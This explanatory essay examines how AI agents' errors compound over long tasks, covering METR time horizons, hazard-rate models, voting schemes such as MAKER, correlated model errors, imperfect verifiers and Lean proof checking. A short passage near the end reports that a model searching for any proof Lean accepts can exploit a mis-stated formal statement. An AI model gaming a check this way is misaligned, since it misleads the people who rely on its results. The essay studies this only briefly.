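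To find where an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a larger set of 228 tasks but reports that relatively few were beyond the latest models. In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

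METR does not publish a 99% time horizon, the length of task an agent can complete with 99% reliability. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Anyone estimating it therefore has to extrapolate from the 50% and 80% values, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

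### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest shape. He suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate for every minute that a person would need for the task. If h is the 50% time horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is then

0.5^(t/h)

Radioactive elements decay in the same way, with h as the half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks and an eighth of three-day tasks. The formula has the same form as LeCun's, with minutes of human work in place of tokens, but Ord proposed it because it roughly fitted METR's results.

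One explanation for a constant hazard rate is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that this is so, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The model also fixes the ratios between time horizons. The 80% time horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about a third, of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours could therefore do tasks of only about a minute and three quarters with 99% reliability.

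The half-life model predicts an 80% time horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 minutes for GPT-5, but METR's published figures are shorter, at 15 and 25 minutes. Ord considered the first gap to be within the margin of error. The GPT-5 gap is larger, but neither comparison tests the model well, because the ratio between METR's 50% and 80% horizons depends entirely on the slope of its logistic curve.

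Human success rates did not fit the half-life model either. In METR's data, they fell to about 50% at an hour and a half but were still above 20% at twelve hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the model predicts about 0.4%, not the 6.25% that Ord gave. This may be because people are better at repairing failed subtasks. Ord also pointed out that METR's human data combine people of different ability, which would make the curve fall more slowly even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

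### Do most failures come early?

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he discusses a new analysis that fitted *Weibull curves* to METR's data. A Weibull curve adds one number to the half-life model, the shape k:

0.5^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, it rises. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6, and changed little as models improved. For people it was about 0.37. Ord concluded that agents' hazard rates probably decline during a task.

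For a given 50% time horizon, a falling hazard rate makes an agent more likely to succeed at very long tasks, but it shortens the tasks the agent can complete with high reliability. If two agents both succeed on half of all two-hour tasks, the one with a falling hazard rate must fail more often early on than the one with a constant rate. With a shape of 0.7, the 99% time horizon is (1/69)^(1/0.7), or about 1/420, of the 50% horizon, compared with about 1/70 in the half-life model. The table shows the results for several shapes, using an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours.

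| Shape k | 80% time horizon | 99% time horizon | Success on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (half-life model) | 39 minutes | 104 seconds | 6% |
| 0.7 | 24 minutes | 17 seconds | 16% |
| 0.6 | 18 minutes | 6 seconds | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | 6 minutes | Under a tenth of a second | 31% |

The last row can't be literally true, because skilled people do many tasks of a few seconds or minutes with at least 99% reliability. Some of the human failures in METR's data may have been unrelated to task length. Weibull curves fitted to tasks that take minutes or hours are poor predictors of reliability on tasks that take seconds, for people and probably for agents too.

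Curves that fit the data about equally well can give very different 99% time horizons. For GPT-5, both METR's type of curve and a Weibull curve can be drawn exactly through the published 50% and 80% values. METR's type then gives a 99% time horizon of 29 seconds and the Weibull curve gives 14 seconds, while the half-life model gives two minutes. The curves can differ far more when fitted to the full data. Ord reports a case where the Weibull curve's 99% time horizon was a twentieth of the one from METR's type of curve, which fitted slightly better overall. He finds the Weibull curve slightly more plausible, but calls 99% time horizons "deeply uncertain".

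The shape also affects forecasts. METR found that time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If that continues, the half-life model implies that the 99% time horizon will reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. With a shape of 0.7, the delay is nearly nine doublings, or about five years. With the same shape and a doubling time of four months, the figure Newsroom America gives, the delay would be about three years. These delays assume that the shape stays the same as agents improve.

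### Easy and hard tasks

The hazard rate in these fits may fall even if no agent becomes more reliable during any task. METR gives an agent different tasks at each length, so its one-hour results come from separate one-hour tasks, not from the first hour of eight-hour tasks.

Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The hazard rate is constant within every task. The agent succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks, 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. Treated as one curve, these figures imply a 27% chance of failure in the first hour but only about a 6% chance per hour between the fourth and the eighth. The apparent hazard rate falls because the agent fails almost all hard tasks that are at least four hours long, so nearly all its successes at those lengths are on easy tasks.

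Ord described this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that a Weibull shape parameter below 1 for the curve across tasks is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard rate within each task. If the fit across tasks gives 0.6, the shape within tasks could be 0.6 or anything higher. Zhao also simulated agents whose hazard rate was constant within every task but differed between tasks. A Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, lower than the value typical of real agents.

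METR's tasks vary in difficulty in ways that aren't captured by how long they take people. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A commenter on the Claude Opus 4.5 post noted that the model had solved a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to 16 hours.

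Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly increased between two and 30 minutes but rose steadily for shorter and longer tasks. Going from a three-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

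### Running the same task twice

Running each task twice can help show whether an agent fails by chance or because some tasks are too hard for it, since a task that is too hard the first time will usually be too hard the second time. If chance alone decided which tasks of the same length an agent solved, an agent with a 50% success rate would succeed on both runs 25% of the time. If it always solved half the tasks and never solved the other half, it would succeed on both runs 50% of the time.

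Zhao turns this into a test of the hazard rate. Suppose the rate is constant within each task. Two runs of a one-hour task then carry the same risk as one run of an equally difficult two-hour task. If the hazard rate falls during a task, the second hour of the long task is safer than a fresh first hour, so the two short runs are riskier than the one long run. A single task would have to be longer than two hours to be as risky. If the hazard rate rises, a single task shorter than two hours is enough. In Zhao's Weibull version of the model,

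chance that both runs succeed at length t = chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t

where k is now the shape within a task. This still holds when some tasks are harder than others, provided that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length.

As a rough illustration, if GPT-5 has a 50% chance of success on the third of tasks where its results are mixed, a single run succeeds half the time overall and two runs both succeed about 42% of the time. On the curve through GPT-5's two published values, a single run's chance of success falls to 42% at about 3 hours 27 minutes, or 1.5 times the 50% time horizon. With a constant hazard rate, it would fall to 42% at twice the horizon. The implied k is about 1.7, which suggests that the hazard rate rises.

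Zhao did the calculation properly on METR's two public releases of individual runs, one with 41,629 runs on 170 tasks and the other with 24,008 runs on 228 tasks. The releases overlap, so the second is not an independent check on the first. No model had a 95% interval entirely within the range that indicates a falling hazard rate. The table shows how many frontier models, defined as those with a 50% time horizon of at least 100 minutes, had an interval entirely within the range that indicates a rising hazard rate.

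| Runs that Zhao compared | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs on the same task | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, but only tasks that METR timed people on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The second row matters because METR launches runs in batches. If an equipment fault spoils a whole batch, its runs will agree for reasons unrelated to the task, and in the test this agreement will look like a rising hazard rate. Pairs from different batches avoid the problem, and the results for all five models in the first release still pointed to a rising rate. In the second release, the result disappears when Zhao leaves out tasks whose human completion times are only estimates.

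The evidence for a rising hazard rate is therefore weaker than the top row suggests. It also depends on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm, including METR's S-shaped curve and a mix of difficulties that is the same at every task length. The case against Ord's revision is stronger, because the Weibull fits can't show that the hazard rate falls within a task and the repeated runs don't show it either.

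Even a clear rise in the hazard rate could have two explanations. Errors might compound, or difficulty might grow faster than the time a task takes humans, so that a four-hour task is, from the start, more than twice as hard for an agent as a two-hour one. Zhao says researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths to tell these explanations apart.

The 99% time horizon over METR's tasks is equally short under either explanation, since it depends only on how often the agent succeeds. But if an agent's failures on short tasks are mainly on a few kinds of task that it always fails, a developer can identify those by testing and avoid using the agent for them, which isn't possible if any task may go wrong at any moment.

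### When a model reads its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues observed every step of a single task, which they designed so that a model needs neither knowledge nor a plan. The model receives a dictionary that assigns five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one word and has to look up the number and add it to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. An earlier error therefore didn't count against later turns unless it made new errors more likely.

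The first tests used models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families that answered directly, without writing out their reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, which had 32 billion parameters, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The error rate per turn rose as the task went on.

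A longer text might be harder for a model to handle even if it contains no errors. To separate this effect from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's previous answers so that either all of them were correct or a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the record was fully correct, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Accuracy was lower the more errors the record contained, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*.

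Larger models handled long tasks better than smaller ones did, but not their own errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record of earlier turns was correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors in it rose. The researchers suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. As with the drifting car, earlier errors put the model in an unfamiliar situation, in this case a record of wrong sums.

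Reasoning through each turn before answering removed the effect in Qwen3 models. They were equally accurate at turn 100 however many earlier answers were wrong, even if all of them were. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. A simpler explanation is that the reasoning from earlier turns had been deleted from the text, and the models didn't refer back to their old answers when they reasoned about the new turn.

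The researchers also tried to help models that didn't reason this way. Showing a model only the most recent turns improved its accuracy, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on anything older. Asking models to check their previous total at every turn had mixed results. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks used up the space available for text, and accuracy collapsed sooner. Voting among several answers helped only slightly.

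In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave a model many words at once and found the largest number of words it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even large models failed beyond about six words. With reasoning, the best models of 2025 differed widely in how many they could handle. The last two columns of the table are calculations that assume a constant error rate and no corrections.

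| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied error rate per step | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 | 98 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 | 19 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 | 5 |

On a test of single steps, all four models would score above 99.8% and look almost identical, although GPT-5 could handle a task 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could. If METR's time horizons follow the same arithmetic, they can keep doubling while accuracy per step creeps from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75%. But a user who needs 99% success can give GPT-5 fewer than a hundred of these simple additions at once. (A spreadsheet would be a better choice.)

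In self-conditioning, errors make later errors more likely, which would produce a rising hazard rate. But it probably doesn't explain Zhao's results for frontier models, because those include reasoning models such as o3 and GPT-5. It might still affect reasoning models in long agent runs, where old mistakes remain in files and notes that the agent has to reread.

### Longer and messier work

Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in less artificial tasks. They read published records of failed agent runs in which other researchers had noted what went wrong, and looked for agents that repeated or built on their earlier mistakes. They found this in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores. One shopping agent, for example, kept rewording its search and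 paging through irrelevant results. These figures depend on the researchers' judgement, and they don't show how many of the runs would have succeeded without the earlier mistakes.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) measured the hazard rate directly in a 20-step task. At each step, an agent could take a small reward, which ended the run, or wait for a larger one at the end. Over 84,540 runs with eight models, most of them small or older, 6.2% took the small reward at the outset and 17.6% took it at some point. After the outset, the average hazard rate works out to only about 0.7% per step.

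Here the task was the same every time, so the reason can't be a mix of easy and hard tasks, but it could be a mix of agents. The researchers told some agents to act as children or to crave the reward, and some models gave in at once far more often than others. Once those had dropped out, the patient agents remained. Among the reasons the agents wrote down, craving accounted for 43% of early failures and 16% of late ones, while tiredness and boredom became more common. Late failures in this game were therefore often of a different kind from early ones, and fixing the early failures would not necessarily fix the late ones.

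Work inside companies is harder to score than any of these tests. In earlier studies, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it. In its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

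*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from the same month, compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on its own use of AI. It reports that the 80% time horizon on real research tasks at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The essay attributes this to the messiness of real work. Part of the effect may be compounding, since a mistake that no automatic test catches can stay in a project for weeks. But an agent that misjudges what its users want would also do badly on real work, and it could make that mistake at the start of a task, before any errors had time to compound.

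## How far can checking and repetition hold errors down?

The case against learned systems in long, high-stakes tasks assumes that nothing catches their errors in time. Engineers dealt with unreliable parts long before language models existed. Early computers ran on thousands of vacuum tubes, any of which could give a wrong signal. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from such parts by having several copies do the same work and taking the majority result.

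### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Von Neumann's basic part takes three yes-or-no signals and passes on whichever value at least two of them have. It gives the wrong output with probability ε. Suppose that three copies of a machine feed their results into this part, and that each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. The chance that at least two copies are wrong is 3η² − 2η³, so the output is wrong with probability

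ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If three copies are each wrong 5% of the time, and the part that takes their majority vote errs with probability ε = 1%, the output is wrong 1.7% of the time. Combining three copies of this whole arrangement with another majority part lowers the figure to 1.1%. A further round lowers it to 1.03%, and more rounds leave it there. In a single chain of such parts, errors would accumulate until the output was wrong about half the time.

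Repetition works only if ε is below 1/6. Above that threshold, the majority parts add errors faster than they remove them. The 1/6 limit applies only to the most favourable wiring. For a machine of any design, von Neumann's proof requires ε below 0.73%, and the number of parts roughly triples with each additional step from input to output. He calculated that 160 steps would take more parts than the then-estimated number of electrons in the universe.

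His second method needs far fewer parts. It replaces each wire with a bundle of wires that should all carry the same signal. A bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are on and "no" if at most 7% are. After each operation, extra parts push a slightly mixed bundle back towards all on or all off. This works if ε is below 1.07%. With ε at 0.5%, von Neumann estimated that an operation would fail 2.7% of the time with 1,000 wires per bundle, four times in a million with 5,000, and less than twice in ten billion with 10,000.

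The bundles therefore need to grow only with the logarithm of the number of operations. In one of von Neumann's examples, a computer with 2,500 tubes should run for eight hours without an error. It would carry out 14 trillion operations in that time and need bundles of 14,000 wires. Making the bundles 25% larger would make it 1,600 times as reliable. Von Neumann considered such bundles impractical with the technology of his day.

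Both methods need errors to be independent. Von Neumann's design shuffles the wires between stages because their errors would become correlated if the same wires always met in the same part. He warned that without the shuffling, a machine might perpetuate its own mistakes. He also assumed that each part always fails with the same probability, whatever its inputs and history, but called this assumption unrealistic.

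### Voting until one answer leads

A language model's answers usually vary from one sample to the next, so a developer can ask it the same question several times and count votes. One rule is to keep sampling until some answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose there are only two candidate answers, the samples are independent, and each is right with probability p. The chance that the wrong answer wins is then

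1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

This is because each series of votes that the right answer wins can be paired with one in which every vote is reversed, so that the wrong answer wins. The original series has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the reversed one. This ratio is the same for every pair, so it equals the odds that the right answer wins.

If a single vote has a 99% chance of being right, each vote added to the required lead, k, multiplies the odds that a step is right by 99. Over a million steps, k = 3 gives about a 36% chance that every step is right, and k = 4 gives about 99%. Each added vote lets a task be 99 times as long with no loss of overall reliability, so k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With k = 6, the system would have a 99.9% chance of completing a billion steps without an error.

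Voting doesn't change how reliable each step has to be, but it can achieve that reliability with a model whose own error rate is far higher than the step allows. The table shows the requirements for a 90% chance of completing a million steps.

| Chance that one sample is right | Lead needed (k) | Average samples per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 40 | 200 |
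| 51% | 402 | About 20,000 |

If p is below 50%, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. This threshold is more lenient than von Neumann's 1/6 because an ordinary program counts the votes, and the formula assumes it never miscounts.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this rule on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In an earlier study, language models working alone had managed five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves, compared with 63 for six disks.

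Their system, MAKER, worked like this:

1. Each move had its own calls to gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. A call contained the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and nothing else about the game so far.
2. The model gave the next move and the position it would lead to, in a fixed format.
3. A program discarded any answer that ran past 750 tokens or broke the format.
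4. The system collected votes until one answer was three ahead.
5. The winning position went into the calls for the next move.

The system made every move correctly. It needed at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. Few moves needed more than three votes, so the first three accounted for most of the cost. The researchers had first measured error rates on a sample of moves to find the cheapest suitable model. They estimated that gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered, including some that reason at length.

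Limiting each call to a single move kept the model from reading its own earlier mistakes. In Sinha and colleagues' addition task, reading such mistakes had made later errors more likely. The limit also made voting affordable. Two series of moves match only if every move matches, so the share of usable votes shrinks as the series gets longer. With a 1% error rate per move, the researchers' formula implies that the whole task would cost about 2.7 times as much with 100 moves per call as with one, and about 23,000 times as much with 1,000.

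An answer's length or faulty format could be a sign that the model was confused. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. In one long answer, the model misread the position, found three legal moves where there should have been one, and repeated itself until it ran out of space. Discarding such answers, instead of trying to repair their format, reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

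Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. In the wrong samples that the researchers published, the model had read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and moved disk 13 onto a peg whose top disk was disk 2. At least eight of the 18 votes must have been wrong, which would almost never happen if every move had an error rate of one in 1,000. The samples that agreed on the illegal move disagreed about the position it would lead to, so the wrong votes were split between two candidates, which made it easier for the correct answer to win.

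The experiment tested only whether a model can carry out a plan, since the researchers supplied the strategy. A few lines of ordinary code would also solve the puzzle without any model. The researchers accept both points and argue that the puzzle is useful because it isolates execution. In a smaller test, their agents had to break up multiplication problems by themselves. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

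The puzzle is also unusually easy to split into separate steps, because every move requires the same kind of decision and the current position contains all the information needed for the next one. Office work rarely has these properties. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes a tax task in which one wrong classification can bias later decisions about jurisdiction, rates and exemptions. Later votes that all start from that wrong classification can agree and still be wrong.

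Voting also fails on some puzzles. *LEAD* (2026) compared the Towers of Hanoi with Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two sets of pieces must swap places. In Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the model o4-mini made errors at most 8% of the time on any step. In Checkers Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but on the larger boards a few had error rates above 50% for both o4-mini and the newer GPT-5.2. Those errors were consistent, so adding more votes could not correct them. The difficult steps often differed between models, which suggests that voting among different models might work better.

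### When the samples share a mistake

Suppose every sample makes the same mistake on one step in 100,000. A million-step run will then contain about ten failures whatever k is, and the chance of no failures is about 1 in 22,000. For the run to succeed 90% of the time, shared mistakes would have to be rarer than about one step in ten million.

Rare mistakes that a model repeats are hard to find in advance. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves, and it got no move wrong both times. This is good evidence that most of its errors were independent. But if it repeatedly got one move in 100,000 wrong, a sample of 10,000 would include no such moves nine times out of ten.

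Researchers often describe the problem with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if they always occur together. N votes are then worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. By this formula, eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.6, as *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) notes in a study of competition mathematics. With a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand voters are worth only about ten.

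However, this formula describes how much the share of right votes varies, not how often the majority is wrong. A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) shows that if the shared influence on the voters never makes them more likely to be wrong than right, a majority vote with enough voters still finds the truth, although it takes more votes. Voting has a limit only because most of the voters are wrong together on some questions.

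*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates that limit for a simple case, where a hidden factor with a bell-shaped distribution makes each question easier or harder for all the voters. The next table applies the result to voters that are each right 99% of the time. The correlation here is between the voters' underlying tendencies to err, so it isn't directly comparable with the ρ above.

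| Correlation | Error rate with unlimited voters | Failures in a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 trillion | Practically 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 93,000 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 | 500 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |

A mild correlation does almost no harm in this model, while a moderate one makes a flawless run of a million steps very unlikely.

### How often do language models make the same mistake?

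*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In another collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Replacing the members of a panel with more accurate models will therefore reduce errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to outvote.

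Later studies have found similar patterns in particular fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. With independent errors, a majority vote among 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would have been right 95% of the time.

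Asking the same model again often adds very little. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), where models stood in for individual voters, Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters. In a test on legal documents in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash gave twelve identical answers to every question, so voting among them could not have changed its decisions. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which examined rough numerical estimates, thirty samples from one small model were typically worth between 1.1 and 1.3 independent samples, and thirty from different small models were worth about 1.7.

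*Model Capability Dominates* reports an attempt to create more variety among voters by giving each a different strategy, such as working backwards or starting with small cases. It didn't help, and the choice of model made a much larger difference than any change to the prompts. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that when a model reasoned before answering, its remaining errors concentrated on the same wrong answer, which makes voting less effective. But the model was also wrong less often, so the number of problems where this mattered fell by a factor of 2.7.

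These findings are consistent with the Hanoi result. Most of gpt-4.1-mini's errors there were slips, which a second sample seldom repeated, whereas the questions about law exposed misconceptions that many models shared. Voting removes slips, but it can't distinguish samples that agree because of a misconception from samples that agree because they are right.

### Checkers that miss errors

A verifier, a check that accepts or rejects a step, can succeed where voting fails. If a model finds the right answer only one time in ten, a wrong answer may well win the vote, but a perfect verifier would accept the right one after ten attempts on average. But real verifiers make mistakes, and even rare mistakes matter over many steps.

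Suppose a model's error rate is 1% per step. A verifier misses 5% of the errors but never rejects a correct step, and the model tries again after every rejection. About one accepted step in 2,000 is then wrong. A task of 1,000 steps succeeds about 60% of the time, compared with 0.004% without the verifier. Over 10,000 steps, the success rate falls below 1%. The verifier allows tasks about 20 times as long at the same success rate, but that rate still falls exponentially with task length. For 90% success over a million steps, the verifier could miss only about one error in 100,000.

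A second verifier that also missed 5% of errors, independently of the first, would raise the success rate over 1,000 steps from 60% to 97.5%. If it missed the same errors as the first, it would add nothing. This is a real danger when the verifier is another language model. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The judge overrated less accurate models because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had chosen them too, and it often favoured models from its own company.

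Voting among the checkers has the same weakness as voting among the models they check. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested models on checking mathematical reasoning step by step. When GPT-OSS 20B gave several verdicts and the majority decided, one of its scores on altered examples fell from 76% to 32%. The study's explanation is that when a model consistently applies a wrong rule, voting only makes it more consistent. Voting did help a model with further training in this kind of checking to locate errors.

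When accepting a wrong step could do serious harm, a user might require more than a majority of checkers to approve it. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used the votes of 28 language models to choose voting thresholds for cases where accepting a bad item does more harm than rejecting a good one, or the reverse. The best threshold depends on how often the models err together, which may be more often on bad items than on good ones. If three checkers each miss 5% of errors independently and all three must approve, one error in 8,000 gets through. But if there are some errors that all three always miss, and these make up 1% of the total, at least 1% get through even when approval must be unanimous.

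False alarms can also do harm. If a verifier rejects correct steps at random, the system only loses time. But if it always rejects the correct answer to a particular question, the model will keep trying until it produces a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. A long series of rejections should therefore make a developer suspicious of the answer that finally passes. Similarly, the 18 votes on move 10,241 were a warning, even though the right move won.

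*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) places MAKER within a general theory in which agents check one another's work and errors stay near zero however many stages there are. The theory assumes that an accepted check is sound, so it leaves out debates between language models, where messages can be persuasive but wrong.

### Checking unfinished work

Checking only complete answers wastes effort when an answer went wrong in its first line. A *process verifier* avoids this by scoring unfinished answers, estimating how likely the model is to reach an acceptable answer from that point. The program can then weight each possible next token by the model's probability for it times the score of the text it would produce, and sample from those weights. If the scores are perfect, this generates acceptable answers efficiently and in the same relative proportions as the model would.

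*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that small errors in a verifier's scores can add up as a text gets longer. In the paper's first example, a model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random, and an answer is acceptable if it contains no *c*. A perfect verifier would score *a* and *b* equally. Suppose the verifier instead scores every text ending in *a* 10% too high, so the program picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Nobody would notice the difference in 100 letters, but 10,000 letters would contain about 5,240 *a*'s, nearly five standard deviations above the intended 5,000.

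All these answers are still acceptable, because none contains a c. The example therefore shows a growing bias toward some acceptable answers over others. That would matter to someone who wanted a representative set of software test cases, but it doesn't mean the program gives more wrong answers.

Their second example is closer to the failures discussed so far. The model writes zeros and ones, and answers with more ones are better. The verifier's scores are correct but arrive one step late, so the score of a text doesn't reflect its last digit. The score therefore can't help the program choose that digit, and the program does no better than it would without a verifier. One step later, the scores show whether the digit was a good choice, but the program can't go back and change it.

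Their algorithm, VGB, lets the program go back. At each point it may add a token or delete the last one. The chance of adding a token is proportional to the model's probability for that token multiplied by the score of the longer text, and the chance of deleting is proportional to the score of the current text. With the late scores, a text that has just received a zero still has a high score, but all its continuations have lower ones. If the program moves at all, it deletes a zero about 65% of the time and a one about 41% of the time. (The version with the mathematical guarantee also pauses at random half the time.)

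Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this stops the verifier's errors from building up. If every score is within a fixed factor of the true value, and the program can check finished answers exactly, then it produces answers in proportions as close to the intended ones as the developer wants, whatever the answers' length. They prove a weaker guarantee for cases without an exact final check. But the number of moves needed to finish an answer grows roughly with the cube of its length, or with the square in an improved version.

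The experiments were small. In the three-letter task, with a verifier that had learned its scores from examples, VGB stayed closer to the intended proportions than the method that only moves forward, and its advantage grew with text length. When a small language model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB came closer to the right mix of lengths but not of types. Most of the improvements required more computation. The results support the theory that going back limits the growth of errors, but they don't show how much it would help a large model with a long job.

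### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics has the most dependable verifiers. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The kernel isn't trained on examples, so there is no reason for it to make the same mistakes as a language model. It could contain a bug, but it is small enough for people to examine closely. A model can fail a thousand times at one step without any of those failures ending up in the finished proof. A longer proof takes more work to find, but its length adds very little to the risk that an invalid step gets through.

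In September 2025, Math, Inc. announced that its AI agent Gauss had completed a Lean proof of the strong prime number theorem, which estimates the number of primes below a given number and bounds the error of that estimate. The mathematicians Terence Tao and Alex Kontorovich had set the challenge in January 2024. According to the company, the work took three weeks and produced about 25,000 lines of code, with more than 1,000 theorems and definitions. If one line in a thousand had been invalid, the proof would have contained about 25 invalid lines, and any one of them would have made Lean reject it. As with the Towers of Hanoi, people supplied part of the plan, in this case through outlines and guidance from experts.

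Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement is what the mathematician had in mind. For the whole numbers from zero up, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, and division by zero as 0. A formal statement can therefore look right but mean something different, which may be much easier to prove. Nothing stops a model that searches for any proof Lean accepts from using such a loophole.

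A mistake of this kind doesn't compound. However long the proof is, a human reader has to check only the final statement and the definitions it depends on, which may fit on a few pages. Proofs about software work the same way, but the specification can be long, and a program that provably meets it may still fail in a situation nobody thought to include.

### What checking needs

Checking and repetition can limit errors over a long task only if a checker can tell right steps from wrong ones, or if the right answer is at least more common than any single wrong answer. The checker must not make the same mistakes as the system it checks. There must also be time to retry a step before anyone acts on it.

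Most of these methods are hard to apply to the drifting car. It issues 30 commands a second, which leaves about 33 milliseconds for each decision. Several networks running side by side could vote in that time, but if they all learned from the same recordings, they would probably share the mistake that matters most. Adding recordings of recoveries, as DAgger does, would help this car more than adding networks.

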